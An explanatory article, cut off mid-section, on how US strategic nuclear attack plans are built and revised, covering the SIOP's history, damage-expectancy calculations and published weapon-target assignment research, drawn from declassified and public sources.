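# Automated revision of US strategic nuclear attack plans and retargeting of missiles and bombers

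## The US nuclear war plan and why it has to be revised

The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) was the United States' plan for strategic nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. It assigned long-range nuclear weapons to targets, mostly in the Soviet Union and later Russia. It also grouped the strikes into sets called attack options. Each option had a stated objective, and the President could order it as a unit. Later plans have different names but serve the same purpose. The plan is secret, and outsiders know about it from declassified papers, reports to Congress and officials' public remarks.

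Staff officers revise the plan constantly, because part of it becomes outdated whenever a missile goes out of service, an adversary builds a new base, or a President asks for an option that the previous one did not want. Revising it means reassigning weapons to targets, rebuilding missile and bomber missions, and loading new data into the weapons. Computers have done part of this work since the Cold War.

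### Three kinds of weapon, one plan

US strategic forces consist of three delivery systems, known as the triad. Intercontinental ballistic missiles sit in underground silos in the United States and can reach their targets in about half an hour. Submarine-launched ballistic missiles are carried on submarines that stay hidden at sea, so an attacker cannot count on destroying them first. Bombers carry bombs or cruise missiles and take hours to reach their targets, but they are the only part of the triad that commanders can recall after launch. Silos are fixed, but planners have to account for the changing launch points of submarines and find routes for bombers past air defences.

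*Strategic Weapons* (1991), a fact sheet from the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, gives a detailed unclassified account of the plan. At that time the triad could carry 2,450 warheads on 1,000 land-based missiles, 5,056 on 592 submarine missiles, and 5,820 bombs and warheads on 293 bombers. Today's force is much smaller. According to Topwar's *Ядерный арсенал США, 2026 год* (2026), a Russian summary of the yearly estimate in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, the United States had about 1,370 warheads on ballistic missiles in February 2026, another 300 at bomber bases, and some 1,930 in storage. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable because the older one gives what the missiles and aircraft could carry and the newer one gives what experts think is deployed.

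The single plan was meant to coordinate the nuclear forces of two armed services. The Air Force's Strategic Air Command ran the bombers and the land-based missiles. When the Navy began to deploy Polaris missiles on submarines, it too had strategic weapons and targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Two staffs working separately could aim at the same installation and leave another uncovered, or send a bomber through the explosion of the other service's missile. In 1960 President Eisenhower also made the head of Strategic Air Command the Director of Strategic Target Planning, with a new Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff in Omaha, Nebraska, to draw up one target list and one plan. The staff finished the first SIOP on 14 December 1960, and it took effect on 1 July 1961. The plan is called "single" because one group prepared it, though it came to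 hold many attack options, each a complicated plan in its own right.

US Strategic Command (STRATCOM) replaced Strategic Air Command in 1992 and took over the planning. In February 2003 it renamed the plan Operations Plan (OPLAN) 8044. Officials described it as a family of plans for a wider range of situations, in place of one large integrated attack. OPLAN 8010 followed in 2008, and by 2013 the version in force was OPLAN 8010-12, "Strategic Deterrence and Force Employment".

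### Who fixes what

The President's decisions about the purpose of a nuclear attack reach the officers who pick aimpoints through a chain of documents, each more detailed than the one above it. GAO described four steps in this process, which had kept the same basic form since Eisenhower's time.

| Who | Document | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| President | A directive or memorandum on national security | National objectives, the demand for a range of attack options, broad categories of target, a secure reserve force |
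| Secretary of Defense | Policy Guidance for the Employment of Nuclear Weapons, under 20 pages | Planning assumptions, targeting objectives, types of target within each category, constraints such as limits on collateral damage |
| Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Annex C of the Joint Strategic Capabilities Plan, about 250 pages | The number of options, the objective of each, the circumstances for its use, the damage to aim for |
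| Target planners | The SIOP | The installations, the aimpoints, the weapon for each, the routes and timings |

A hypothetical case shows how one sentence of presidential guidance leads to thousands of planning decisions. A President asks for a way to strike a regional adversary's nuclear forces while sparing its cities. The Secretary of Defense lists the types of installation that count as nuclear forces and sets a limit on civilian harm. The Chairman requires one small option with that objective and specifies how much damage each installation must sustain for the strike to count as a success. The target planners then go through the list of known installations, drop those too close to a town, and choose a weapon for each of the rest.

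The target planners had a good deal of discretion in that last step. They decided which installations to attack and with which weapons, and they already used a computer model to place the aimpoints. Officials also consulted them before changing the Secretary's guidance, asking how they would interpret the new wording and how it would affect the plan. Civilian officials in the Pentagon reviewed the result.

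Two cautions apply to this account. GAO did not see the policy documents themselves and relied on briefings, manuals and interviews, though the Defense Department confirmed the description as accurate. It is also 35 years old. The upper part of the chain, at least, seems to survive: when Colby (2026), in *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, described the guidance that his office was reviewing, he named the President's guidance to the department, the Secretary's authorities and guidance, and the responsibilities of STRATCOM's commander. (The Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a second name since September 2025.)

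### Four acts that people run together

"Automated retargeting" can mean several things, and anyone judging a system needs to know which of them it does. Suppose the plan assigns missile M to installation A, and analysts report that A has closed.

To reoptimise the plan, planners or their software recalculate which weapon should go to which aimpoint. An aimpoint is the spot at which a weapon is aimed, and it may cover several installations. M might go to installation B. Or B's present weapon might be more useful at C, with M replacing it at B, so that one base closure would change the targets of two weapons. Either way, the result is a proposal in a file, and the weapons themselves are unchanged.

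Retargeting means assigning a different target to a particular missile or bomber. This can be done without recalculating the whole plan. For example, when a missile goes into maintenance, a planner may assign its target to a spare.

Reprogramming means loading the data for the new mission into the computer of the missile or aircraft. Until that happens, M would still fly to A, even if every document in Omaha lists B.

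The President orders a nuclear attack through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, procedures and systems used to direct nuclear forces. Planners can reoptimise, retarget and reprogram for decades without a President ordering an attack, as they did throughout the Cold War. A President can also order an attack option that nobody has revised for months.

The distinction matters for claims about both speed and danger. A program that recomputes the plan in minutes does not shorten the time crews need to load the data into the missiles. People also review the calculations before the results reach a weapon, but there may be no such review to catch an error in the loaded data.

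### What forces a revision

Pentagon officials told GAO that revisions had mostly come from changes in US forces or in the targets, and more recently also from changes in guidance. Their account also includes a change in the estimates as a cause.

The weapons available for the war plan can change for ordinary reasons. In 1990 the Air Force removed its Short-Range Attack Missiles from bombers on alert because officials had doubts about the safety of the ageing warheads. Any target assigned to those missiles then needed a different weapon.

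Planners add and drop targets in far greater numbers. The National Target Base, the list of installations that fit the guidance, held about 16,000 entries in 1985, 12,500 in 1991 and 2,500 by 2001. Much of that fall reflects the end of the Cold War, which changed both which installations existed and what Presidents wanted to threaten. Guidance can also remove a target that still exists. For example, a stricter limit on collateral damage may keep an important installation out of a particular option.

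The plan can need revision even when only the estimates behind it have changed. Planners judge a strike by its damage expectancy, the estimated probability that a target suffers the specified level of damage. That probability depends on the target's hardness, meaning how much blast it can withstand. The estimated hardness of some Soviet targets changed several times. Only one of these changes resulted from Soviet work to strengthen the targets; the Defense Intelligence Agency made the others because of new test results, computer studies or intelligence. In an invented example, a target's damage expectancy might fall from 72 per cent to 56 per cent because an analyst revised a table. Planners would then have to consider a second weapon or accept the lower figure. Changes in estimates of US weapons, such as their reliability or their chance of surviving until launch, can have the same effect.

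The staff could not absorb all of this at once. A new SIOP came into force every 1 October, and each took about 18 months to build, so work on the next plan overlapped with upkeep of the current one. The staff made minor changes during the year but held larger ones for the next plan, because forcing them into the existing one would have been too disruptive and could, officials said, have made it "unworkable". As a result, a big change in the world might take a year or more to show up in the plan. That delay is tolerable in a peaceful year but a problem in a crisis, and most later proposals for faster software aim to shorten it.

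### The demand for more and smaller options

Under the 1950s policy of massive retaliation, according to GAO, a President facing an attack on the United States or its allies could either do nothing or launch an enormous counterattack. The Kennedy administration wanted something in between, so Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara had the planners divide the second SIOP into a handful of options that separated strikes on Soviet nuclear forces from strikes on other military targets and on cities. This began flexible response, the idea that a President should have a range of replies and some chance of ending a war before it became total.

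The attack options were still vast in January 1974, when President Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242. In April his Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, issued the employment guidance that turned it into instructions for planners. The new policy called for limited attacks meant to stop a war early and for withholding attacks on some targets, on the reasoning that an enemy would have a motive to stop if it still had something to lose.

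President Carter's directive of July 1980, PD-59, went beyond adding attack options by requiring command systems that could last through a prolonged nuclear war and the ability to choose new targets during it, including moving military forces. A target list prepared in peacetime cannot fully meet that second requirement. President Reagan's directive, which GAO dates to November 1981, again required a range of attack options, along with survivable communications and a secure reserve of weapons for use after a first exchange. President Bush reaffirmed it in 1989.

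Each added option needs its own targets and weapons, missions that do not interfere with one another, and an estimate of what it would achieve. A single change in forces or in estimates of target hardness may then affect many options. When Presidents asked for more flexibility, they also increased the planning work.

After the Cold War the plan had fewer targets, spread over more countries. In 1997 President Clinton replaced the 1981 directive, and planners put China back into the SIOP, from which they had removed it in the 1970s. By 1999 the target base reportedly covered Russia, China, North Korea, Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. A family of plans suits small strikes against several possible adversaries better than a plan for one large attack does, but such strikes are harder to prepare in advance because planners cannot foresee every regional crisis. In deliberate planning, they prepare options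 in peacetime, over months and with full review. In adaptive planning, they prepare new ones during a crisis or war because the existing options do not fit.

### Pressures in 2026

China's nuclear build-up adds to the targets US planners have to consider. The Pentagon's 2024 report on Chinese military power estimated that China had passed 600 operational warheads and would have more than 1,000 by 2030. Sajovic's *Američani posodabljajo doktrino glede jedrskega orožja*, a Slovenian article on the US review, gives similar figures, up from about 250 a few years earlier, and adds that China has built hundreds of new missile silos. Each silo is a potential aimpoint, and a demanding one. The Biden administration's 2024 report on nuclear employment strategy, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, accordingly said that the United States "confronts multiple nuclear competitors" and required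 planning to account for this. It left open whether the deployed force should grow to match.

The guidance is now under review again. The Trump administration decided against a full Nuclear Posture Review, the public document that recent Presidents have issued, and chose what Colby called a "relook at the employment guidance". He told a STRATCOM conference in August 2026 that the purpose was to expand the President's options, and he placed the effort in the tradition of flexible response and credited Schlesinger. Gulf News' *Pentagon official warns of regional nuclear war* (2026) reports that he worries about a conventional regional war in which someone uses a few nuclear weapons and the other side, with very little time to decide, mistakes a limited move for the start of a total attack.

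Some of the review's expected recommendations are public. According to Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), the review is expected to call for additional limited options and probably new types of tactical weapon, meaning shorter-range and lower-yield arms for battlefield use, but no change in declared US policy on when to use nuclear weapons. NBC News also reported less weight on damage limitation, the requirement to be able to defeat an enemy's nuclear forces, for instance by destroying them on the ground before launch. Neither Colby nor STRATCOM's commander, Admiral Richard Correll, discussed that change at length. If both changes reach the final guidance, a weaker damage-limitation requirement could reduce the planners' work by leaving fewer aimpoints among China's new silos, while the additional limited options would increase it because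 there would be more separate plans to build and keep current.

The proposal has critics on two sides. In a letter to the Defense Secretary, quoted in Wilkins's *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley argue that leaders will see lower-yield weapons as more usable and so become more likely to use them. Advocates of a larger force argue that a limited strike is a credible threat only if the United States would also win at every higher level of escalation, so neglecting strategic superiority undermines the small options too (Arms Control Association, *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance*, 2026). A defence official responded that an adversary will not find extreme choices credible, according to the NBC report relayed in NDTV's *New Nuclear Plan As US Updates War Strategy Against China Or Russia*.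 No nuclear powers have fought a limited nuclear war with each other, so planning data cannot settle these arguments about how frightened leaders would behave.

It is also publicly unclear whether the new guidance is in force. In September 2026, Colby told the Senate in written testimony that the Pentagon was "increasing" the President's nuclear options (Klippenstein 2026, *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*). On 24 November, the two senators were still asking for a classified briefing on the review and wanted answers by 15 December (Defense Daily, *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*). Colby has said the review was not designed for the public, so a signed directive could exist without an announcement.

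The limits on US and Russian forces have also ended. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, expired in February 2026. It also allowed each side 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Accounts of what followed differ. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Russian officials say that Washington refused an offer. When those six months were up, Коммерсантъ's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), an article in a Russian daily, said that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits and that Washington had declined, preferring to seek a better agreement that included China. In October the Kremlin was still saying that its offer had received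 no reply, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*.

President Trump wants three-way talks, but Beijing has been reluctant because its arsenal is much smaller. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article in the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reported that Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Even by that account, the agreement was a statement of principle with no numbers.

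Now that the treaty has ended, planners can no longer treat the number of deployed US warheads as fixed. The Arms Control Association reports that Congress has funded work to open more missile tubes on Ohio-class submarines and has told the Pentagon to plan for putting extra warheads on land-based missiles. Each added warhead would need an aimpoint and a place in an attack option. Inspections of Russian deployments stopped in 2020 and now have no legal basis, and planners must rely on US intelligence alone for the number of Russian warheads.

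## How the plan is built, from target list to expected damage

In 1991, GAO described an 18-month cycle in which planners gave each warhead an aimpoint and a place in an attack option. The cycle had three phases. In the targeting phase, planners chose targets and allocated weapons to them. In the application phase, which overlapped with the other two, they built a mission for each weapon and made sure that the missions did not interfere with one another. In the analysis phase, they estimated the damage. Planners have since shortened the cycle.

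GAO's account gives little detail on how the staff did each step. Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964), once Top Secret, fills some of the gaps by describing how the staff built SIOP-63, the plan in force during the Cuban missile crisis. That plan took about eight months from the arrival of the guidance to the final briefing, and the staff worked longer days to finish it.

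### From inventory to aimpoints

Planners drew the National Target Base from the Target Data Inventory, a larger catalogue of installations that the Defense Intelligence Agency managed. The targets fell into four categories: nuclear forces, military and political leadership, other military forces, and war-supporting industry. The guidance made clear which categories mattered most but gave them no explicit values, so the staff had to judge how a command post compared with an airfield. In 1962 the inventory held about 12,000 installations, and the staff gave a relative value to each one it kept.

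In the next step, the staff used computers. For SIOP-63, these grouped adjoining installations into "target islands" and then found the smallest number of aimpoints that would meet the damage criteria. By 1991 the staff was using a model to place aimpoints where the weapon with the lowest yield, or explosive power, could still do the required damage. These goals can conflict, so people have to choose the goal before a computer can look for the best answer. Using the fewest aimpoints may mean using one large weapon to cover several installations, even where smaller weapons placed closer to each would keep yields lower.

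The planners also had to specify the required level of damage, because the number of aimpoints depends on it. Suppose installations A and B are close together. If a weapon aimed at A arrives, it has a 90 per cent chance of damaging A as required and a 50 per cent chance for B. Aiming between them changes the chances to 80 per cent for A and 75 per cent for B. One aimpoint is therefore enough if planners want at least a 70 per cent chance for each installation, but 85 per cent requires two aimpoints and so at least two weapons.

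According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents, the damage criteria of the first SIOP called for three 80-kiloton weapons to destroy a city like Nagasaki, which the United States had bombed with a single 22-kiloton weapon. The Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commanders complained that the plan's damage levels were too high. They wanted planners to count fire and radiation as well as blast, which would have allowed fewer weapons for the same targets.

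Once the aimpoints were set, the target staff chose a weapon for each by comparing the range, yield, accuracy and speed of the available weapons with the location, hardness and urgency of the targets. A bomber, for example, might carry a suitable bomb but arrive hours too late to destroy an enemy missile in its silo. Mathematicians can treat the assignment of weapons to aimpoints as an optimisation problem.

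### From allocations to missions

A weapon paired with an aimpoint also needs a route to it. The 1964 history describes how a planner planned this for a single sortie, meaning one mission by one aircraft or missile. The planner chose a sortie and took an aimpoint from the priority list, then studied the enemy's defences and drew up a preliminary route. If the sortie could meet the demands of the route, the planner tentatively committed it and estimated its chance of arriving, allowing for the factors that reduced it. If that chance was too low, the planner looked for ways to improve it. If there were none, the planner gave the aimpoint to another sortie and tried to find a different aimpoint for the rejected sortie. The plan had 1,712 aircraft and 247 ballistic missiles committed to it in August 1962.

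The staff then put the data for each sortie on machine-processed cards and sent them to the commands supplying the forces, which prepared detailed flight plans from take-off to the base where the aircraft would land after the strike. When the data came back in late May, after people had spent months designing the missions, the staff checked it and used a computer to resolve conflicts over when each weapon would reach its target.

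Timing matters because one explosion can destroy or disable another US weapon nearby. GAO says planners avoided this by varying launch times or changing an incoming aircraft's speed. But a bomber delayed ten minutes to avoid one explosion may run into the next. The planners also reviewed NATO's separate nuclear plan for overlaps with their own. Nobody checked French plans this way, because France did not commit its forces to NATO.

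Some requirements conflicted in ways that had no good solution. The guidance for SIOP-63 limited the fallout that US weapons could cause in friendly, neutral and satellite countries around the edges of the Soviet Union and China. Planners reduced yields, raised the height of the explosions, changed tactics and switched delivery vehicles, but in May 1962 the estimated doses were still above the limits at some of the points they checked. The Joint Chiefs approved the plan in June anyway, asked the staff to keep looking for alternatives, and had the Joint Staff review the limits. Modern software could show planners much sooner that no plan satisfies every requirement, but someone with authority would still have to decide which requirement to relax.

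In the 1991 process, the planners briefed civilian officials and the Joint Staff on the targets and aimpoints at the end of the application phase, which gave both groups a chance to raise such problems before the plan was complete.

### Attack option purity

By 1991 planners were also following a rule they called "attack option purity", under which each bomber or missile had targets in only one attack option.

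A missile might carry three warheads, two aimed at missile silos in one attack option and the third aimed at a barracks in another. If the President orders only the strike on the silos, the third warhead either hits a barracks he meant to spare or goes to waste. Under attack option purity, planners would not build such a mission.

In SIOP-63, by contrast, an aircraft's targets could differ between the five attack options. The history describes the extra targeting as a heavy load on a staff of 186. This older method gets more use out of a limited force because the same aircraft is available for several options. But planners have to build and check several missions for it, and in a war its crew has to fly the right one.

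GAO does not explain why the practice changed. One likely benefit is that planners can change a weapon's mission without tracing the effects through every other option. But a weapon reserved for one option may go unused when the President orders another, a drawback that matters more as the number of options grows.

### Damage expectancy

In the analysis phase, planners used a computer model to estimate what the strikes would achieve. Their main measure was damage expectancy:

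damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

GAO breaks the probability of arrival into three parts: pre-launch survivability (the chance that the weapon escapes destruction before launch), reliability (the chance that it works) and penetration (the chance that it gets past the enemy's defences). The probability of damage depends on the weapon's yield, accuracy and height of burst, on the target's size and hardness, and on the target's distance from the aimpoint. Two installations covered by the same weapon at a shared aimpoint can therefore have different damage expectancies.

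Suppose a weapon has a 0.9 chance of surviving until launch, a 0.9 chance of working and a 0.9 chance of getting through the defences. Its probability of arrival is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. If it has a 0.8 chance of doing the required damage once it arrives, the damage expectancy is 0.729 × 0.8, or about 0.583.

Planners could assign more than one weapon to an aimpoint when a single weapon was not expected to do enough damage. A second weapon adds less if both can fail for the same reason.

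| Weapons on the aimpoint | Calculation | Damage expectancy |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.729 × 0.8 | 0.583 |
| Two, with independent risks | 1 − (1 − 0.583)² | 0.826 |
| Two that share the survivability risk | 0.9 × [1 − (1 − 0.648)²] | 0.788 |
| Two that share the survivability and reliability risks | 0.81 × [1 − (1 − 0.72)²] | 0.746 |

The third row might describe two missiles at a base that an enemy attack either destroys completely or misses. The attack has a 0.1 chance of destroying both missiles before launch. If the base survives, each missile has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.648 chance of success, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.876. Multiplying that by the base's 0.9 chance of survival gives 0.788. The last row is closer to two warheads on the same missile, where one engine failure loses both.

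Adding more missiles from that base cannot raise the expectancy above 0.9. This is a good reason for cross-targeting, which means covering a high-priority target with weapons from different delivery systems. For the same reason, software can overstate the expectancy if it treats every weapon as independent. The error in the example is about four percentage points, and it grows with the common risk.

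The chance of failing to arrive also helps explain why the United States kept many more strategic warheads than it had aimpoints. *The Matrix of Deterrence* (Kristensen, 2001) describes the Phoenix Study, a 1991 Strategic Air Command analysis of how large the force should be. Its rule of thumb was 20 warheads for every eight aimpoints, or 2.5 each. On that basis, Kristensen calculates that 6,000 warheads would correspond to 2,400 aimpoints covering 2,500 to 3,500 installations. With the invented arrival probability of 0.729 and independent risks, two warheads would give a 92.7 per cent chance that at least one arrived, and three would give 98 per cent. The Phoenix Study simplified the other half of the formula by assuming that any weapon that arrived would cause the intended damage.

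### What 60 per cent means

GAO explains that a damage expectancy of 60 per cent means a 60 per cent probability of damaging any eligible target to the level set in the guidance. In the other 40 per cent of cases, the damage could range from just below that level to none. An attack that destroys most of a factory's buildings can therefore count as a failure if the required level was slightly higher.

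The figure is the chance of reaching the required damage on a single target, not the share of the target destroyed or the chance that a whole attack option succeeds. If an option has ten targets at 60 per cent each, with independent risks, planners should expect to reach the required damage on six of them on average. The chance of reaching it on all ten is 0.6 to the power of ten, or about 0.6 per cent, so the 60 per cent figure would badly mislead a President who needs every target destroyed.

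An average can also hide large differences between targets. If half the targets in an option have a damage expectancy of 90 per cent and the other half have 30 per cent, the average is 60 per cent. But if the targets at 30 per cent include the missiles the enemy could use to retaliate, the option is much weaker than one with 60 per cent for every target.

The 1991 guidance set damage levels for targets but no minimum expectancy for an attack option as a whole. Officers and officials had to judge whether a result was good enough. According to GAO, they would probably have asked for more or better weapons if results had fallen to levels they found unacceptable. The guidance for SIOP-63 had been more specific about some targets. It called for a 90 per cent expectation of severe damage to bomber bases and known missile sites, among others, but let planners go lower if they lacked the forces.

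GAO also says the model left out weapons assigned to relocatable targets, such as mobile missile launchers. The planners presented the finished plan, with its damage estimates, to the Joint Staff and then to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs for approval. Civilian officials received a summary and checked it against the guidance. A Pentagon official told GAO that the President had been briefed on the plan in 1989 and 1990.

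### Where the probabilities come from

Planners take reliability and accuracy figures from weapons tests. Air Force Global Strike Command's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile (ICBM) Operational Test and Evaluation (OT&E)* (2023) lists providing these "planning factors" to the head of STRATCOM as one purpose of testing land-based missiles. The tests include real launches and simulated ones in which no missile is fired. The weapons should be as representative of the deployed force as possible and the operators should be typical military users, because a specially prepared missile with a hand-picked crew would overstate the force's performance.

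U.S. Strategic Command's rules are in its *Guidelines for Nuclear Weapon System Operational Testing and Reporting* (2025), an instruction of June 2020 that is public only in part. Hayes (2026) examines the released portions in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*. The damage formula has much the same structure as in 1991, but the probability of arrival has one more term, the chance that the weapon avoids hitting terrain on its way. The probability of damage includes accuracy as circular error probable, the radius within which half of the weapons should land or explode.

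Under the instruction, the military services test a new weapon enough times to estimate its reliability and accuracy with a stated precision. They then test it every year to find out whether either figure has worsened by more than a set amount. The thresholds are secret, but an invented example shows why such a decline is hard to detect with few tests. Suppose a missile's reliability has fallen from 90 to 80 per cent, and the service launches ten in a year and raises an alarm if three or more fail. It would miss the decline about two times in three. When it did, planners would keep using 90 per cent, and they would calculate an expectancy of 58.3 per cent for the weapon in the worked example when the correct figure was 51.8.

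A service that cannot run enough tests has to ask STRATCOM for a waiver and estimate the smallest decline in reliability it could still detect. Software that recalculates the plan needs that uncertainty as well as the reliability figure. Otherwise it may reassign weapons to gain a percentage point when the test data are too imprecise to show which plan is better.

Hayes's main criticism is that planners leave out the probability that a crew will receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to commit a weapon. The services measure this, and STRATCOM uses the results to identify deficiencies and trends, but does not include them in weapon reliability or the probability of arrival. In Hayes's example, a missile with a reliability of 0.90 and a crew with a 0.85 chance of receiving the order and acting on it have a combined probability of 0.765. Applying the same 0.85 to the single weapon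 in the worked example would lower its figure from 58.3 per cent to 49.6.

There is a case for keeping communications risk separate from damage expectancy. Damage expectancy can help a planner compare weapons on the assumption that the order gets through, and a communications risk common to all of them would not change which single weapon was best for an aimpoint. Ashton Carter, later Secretary of Defense, argued in a 1987 analysis, which Hayes discusses, that no single number could describe communications in a nuclear war, because links would fail and recover as the attack went on. These are reasons to state the assumption next to the result. A leader who sees "58 per cent" without that note could easily take it for the chance that an order given now would destroy the target. Hayes worries that this kind of confidence could make a President more willing to use nuclear weapons.

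Earlier critics instead thought planners were too conservative. In 1961 the Atlantic and Pacific commands' representatives on the planning staff complained that its methods underestimated weapon effects and gave US forces too low a chance of success. Thirty years later, GAO still found that planners tended to be conservative because they wanted to be sure of meeting their objectives. Both this criticism and the opposite one can be correct, because planners may underestimate the destruction an arriving weapon causes and also overlook the chance that its crew never receives the order.

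### What one lost weapon changes

Suppose that aimpoint P is assigned two weapons with independent risks of failure, which together give a damage expectancy of 82.6 per cent. One of them, missile M, leaves service after an inspection, and the expectancy falls to 58.3 per cent. If planners can accept that, they only have to correct the damage estimate and remove M's mission from the plan. If the guidance calls for 80 per cent, they need a substitute weapon and may have to change other parts of the plan to provide it.

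| Step | What planners have to redo |
|---|---|
| Target base | Nothing, because the installations at P still fit the guidance |
| Aimpoints | Nothing if the substitute has a similar yield and accuracy; otherwise, check that P still covers every installation assigned to it |
| Allocation | Find a weapon that can reach P in time, and find cover for any aimpoint that loses its weapon as a result |
| Missions and timing | Build the substitute's mission and check its timing against other missions |
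| Damage estimate | Recalculate the figures for every affected aimpoint and attack option |

A spare missile with one warhead would keep the change small. But if the only suitable substitute is a three-warhead missile from another attack option, attack option purity requires moving all three warheads to P's option. Three aimpoints in the other option then lose a weapon, and planners must find a use for the two extra warheads. The loss of one warhead has affected at least four aimpoints and two attack options. A faster program for allocating weapons would help with only part of this, since someone would still have to build the new missions and check their timing.

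The example also suggests why officials feared that large changes could make a plan in force "unworkable", though GAO does not record their detailed reasoning. Planners can trace the effects of one loss, but with hundreds of changes at once, the weapon substituted at one aimpoint may already be the substitute at another, and a new arrival time may undo a fix made the day before. The forces must also be able to carry out the current plan while planners revise it. If an order came when only half the plan had been revised, two weapons might go to one aimpoint and none to another, or a bomber following the old schedule might fly into an explosion timed to the new one.

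Saving large changes for the next annual plan let the staff work through all the steps before any of the changes took effect. Plans were hard to keep fixed even before they came into force. The staff had essentially finished matching forces to targets for SIOP-63 on 19 April 1962, but it was still making changes in late May because new high-priority installations kept being added to the target list.

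## Assigning weapons to targets as an optimisation problem

Mathematicians have published research in open journals since the 1950s on how to allocate weapons to targets, known as the weapon-target assignment problem. In these papers a target is whatever a weapon has to hit, so it corresponds to an aimpoint in the war plan. Many of the papers concern missile defence, where the weapons are interceptors and the targets are incoming missiles. The core mathematics is the same for attack and defence, and many results apply to both.

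### The formula

A planner starts with a value for each target, a stock of weapons of each type, and the chance that one weapon of a given type destroys a given target. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, define the task as finding the assignment that leaves the lowest expected value of surviving targets:

minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

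Vⱼ is the value of target j, pᵢⱼ is the chance that one weapon of type i destroys it, and xᵢⱼ is the number of weapons of that type sent to it. A target's chance of surviving is the product of the chances that each weapon sent to it fails. Multiplying that chance by the target's value, then adding the results for all targets, gives the total value expected to survive. The planner cannot use more weapons of any type than the stock holds, and can assign only whole numbers of weapons.

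In nuclear planning, p would be a single weapon's damage expectancy against the target. The surviving and destroyed value add up to a fixed total, so minimising the surviving value maximises the destroyed value. The examples below use the destroyed value because it is easier to follow.

Multiplying the chances of failure is correct only if the weapons fail independently, a condition that *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) states. Two missiles stationed at the same vulnerable base do not meet this condition.

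### Why the second weapon adds less

Suppose targets A, B and C have values of 10, 6 and 3, and a planner has four identical weapons, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying any target. The first weapon on A adds 10 × 0.7 = 7 to the expected value destroyed. A second weapon on A matters only if the first fails, which happens 30 per cent of the time, so it adds 10 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2.1.

| Target | First weapon adds | Second weapon adds | Third weapon adds |
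|---|---|---|---|
| A (value 10) | 7.0 | 2.1 | 0.63 |
| B (value 6) | 4.2 | 1.26 | 0.38 |
| C (value 3) | 2.1 | 0.63 | 0.19 |

The best plan takes the four largest numbers in the table: 7, 4.2, 2.1 and 2.1. It puts two weapons on A and one each on B and C, and destroys an expected 15.4 of the total value of 19. Putting all four on A would destroy only 9.9.

These diminishing returns make the problem nonlinear. When a manager assigns workers to jobs, each pairing can have a fixed score, and the total is the sum of the scores. But the contribution of a weapon sent to A depends on how many other weapons are sent there.

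### Early methods

An early way round this difficulty was to approximate the problem with a linear one. *A Target Assignment Problem* (Manne, 1957) showed that linear programming, a standard technique for problems in which every relation is a straight line, would usually come close to the right answer. The journal *Operations Research* published the paper the following year.

Manne also reported a reformulation, which he credited to the mathematician George Dantzig, that uses logarithms to turn the multiplication of survival probabilities into addition. A weapon that leaves a target with a one-in-two chance of surviving adds one point to that target's score, and a weapon that leaves it a one-in-four chance adds two. A target with three points has a one-in-eight chance of surviving. Because the points add up, most of the problem becomes linear. Only the relationship between points and survival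 is still a curve, which a program can approximate with short straight lines.

An ordinary linear program may still assign half a weapon to A and half to B. When Ahuja and colleagues let their program split weapons, its estimate of the best achievable result was 4 to 23 per cent away from the true one. When they required whole weapons, the error was at most about 2 per cent, but the calculation usually took longer.

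Weapons count as identical if they all have the same chance of destroying a given target, even if that chance differs between hard and soft targets. In that case, planners can simply assign weapons one at a time, sending each to the target where it adds most. This exact method dates back to *On Optimum Target Assignments* (den Broeder, Ellison and Emerling, 1959). It works because each additional weapon sent to a target adds less than the one before, so choosing the largest gain available never blocks a better combination later.

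The one-at-a-time rule can fail when weapons differ. Suppose weapon X has a 0.75 chance against A and a 0.7 chance against B, while weapon Y has a 0.7 chance against A and cannot reach B. The rule first assigns X to A, for a gain of 7.5. Y can then only be assigned to A, where it adds 1.75, for a total of 9.25. Assigning Y to A and X to B would have given 11.2. The rule does worse because it uses X, the only weapon that can reach B, on a target that Y could have covered.

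The nuclear arsenal contained many types of weapon, so researchers moved on to mixed stocks. *An Optimum Allocation of Different Weapons to a Target Complex* (1963) compared methods that give whole numbers of weapons with continuous methods, which can give fractions. It preferred the continuous methods when weapons greatly outnumber targets. Rounding 40.5 weapons to 40 does little harm, whereas rounding half a weapon to none leaves a target uncovered. Day's method, in *Allocating Weapons to Target Complexes by Means of Nonlinear Programming* (1966), first solved a set of small targeting problems, then used the results to solve one large allocation problem. He presented it as a way to combine existing techniques to get an approximate answer.

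### What NP-completeness means

In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the general problem is NP-complete. The term applies to yes-or-no questions, in this case whether any assignment leaves a surviving value at or below a given figure. A computer can quickly check a proposed assignment with the formula, but finding one that meets the limit may take far longer.

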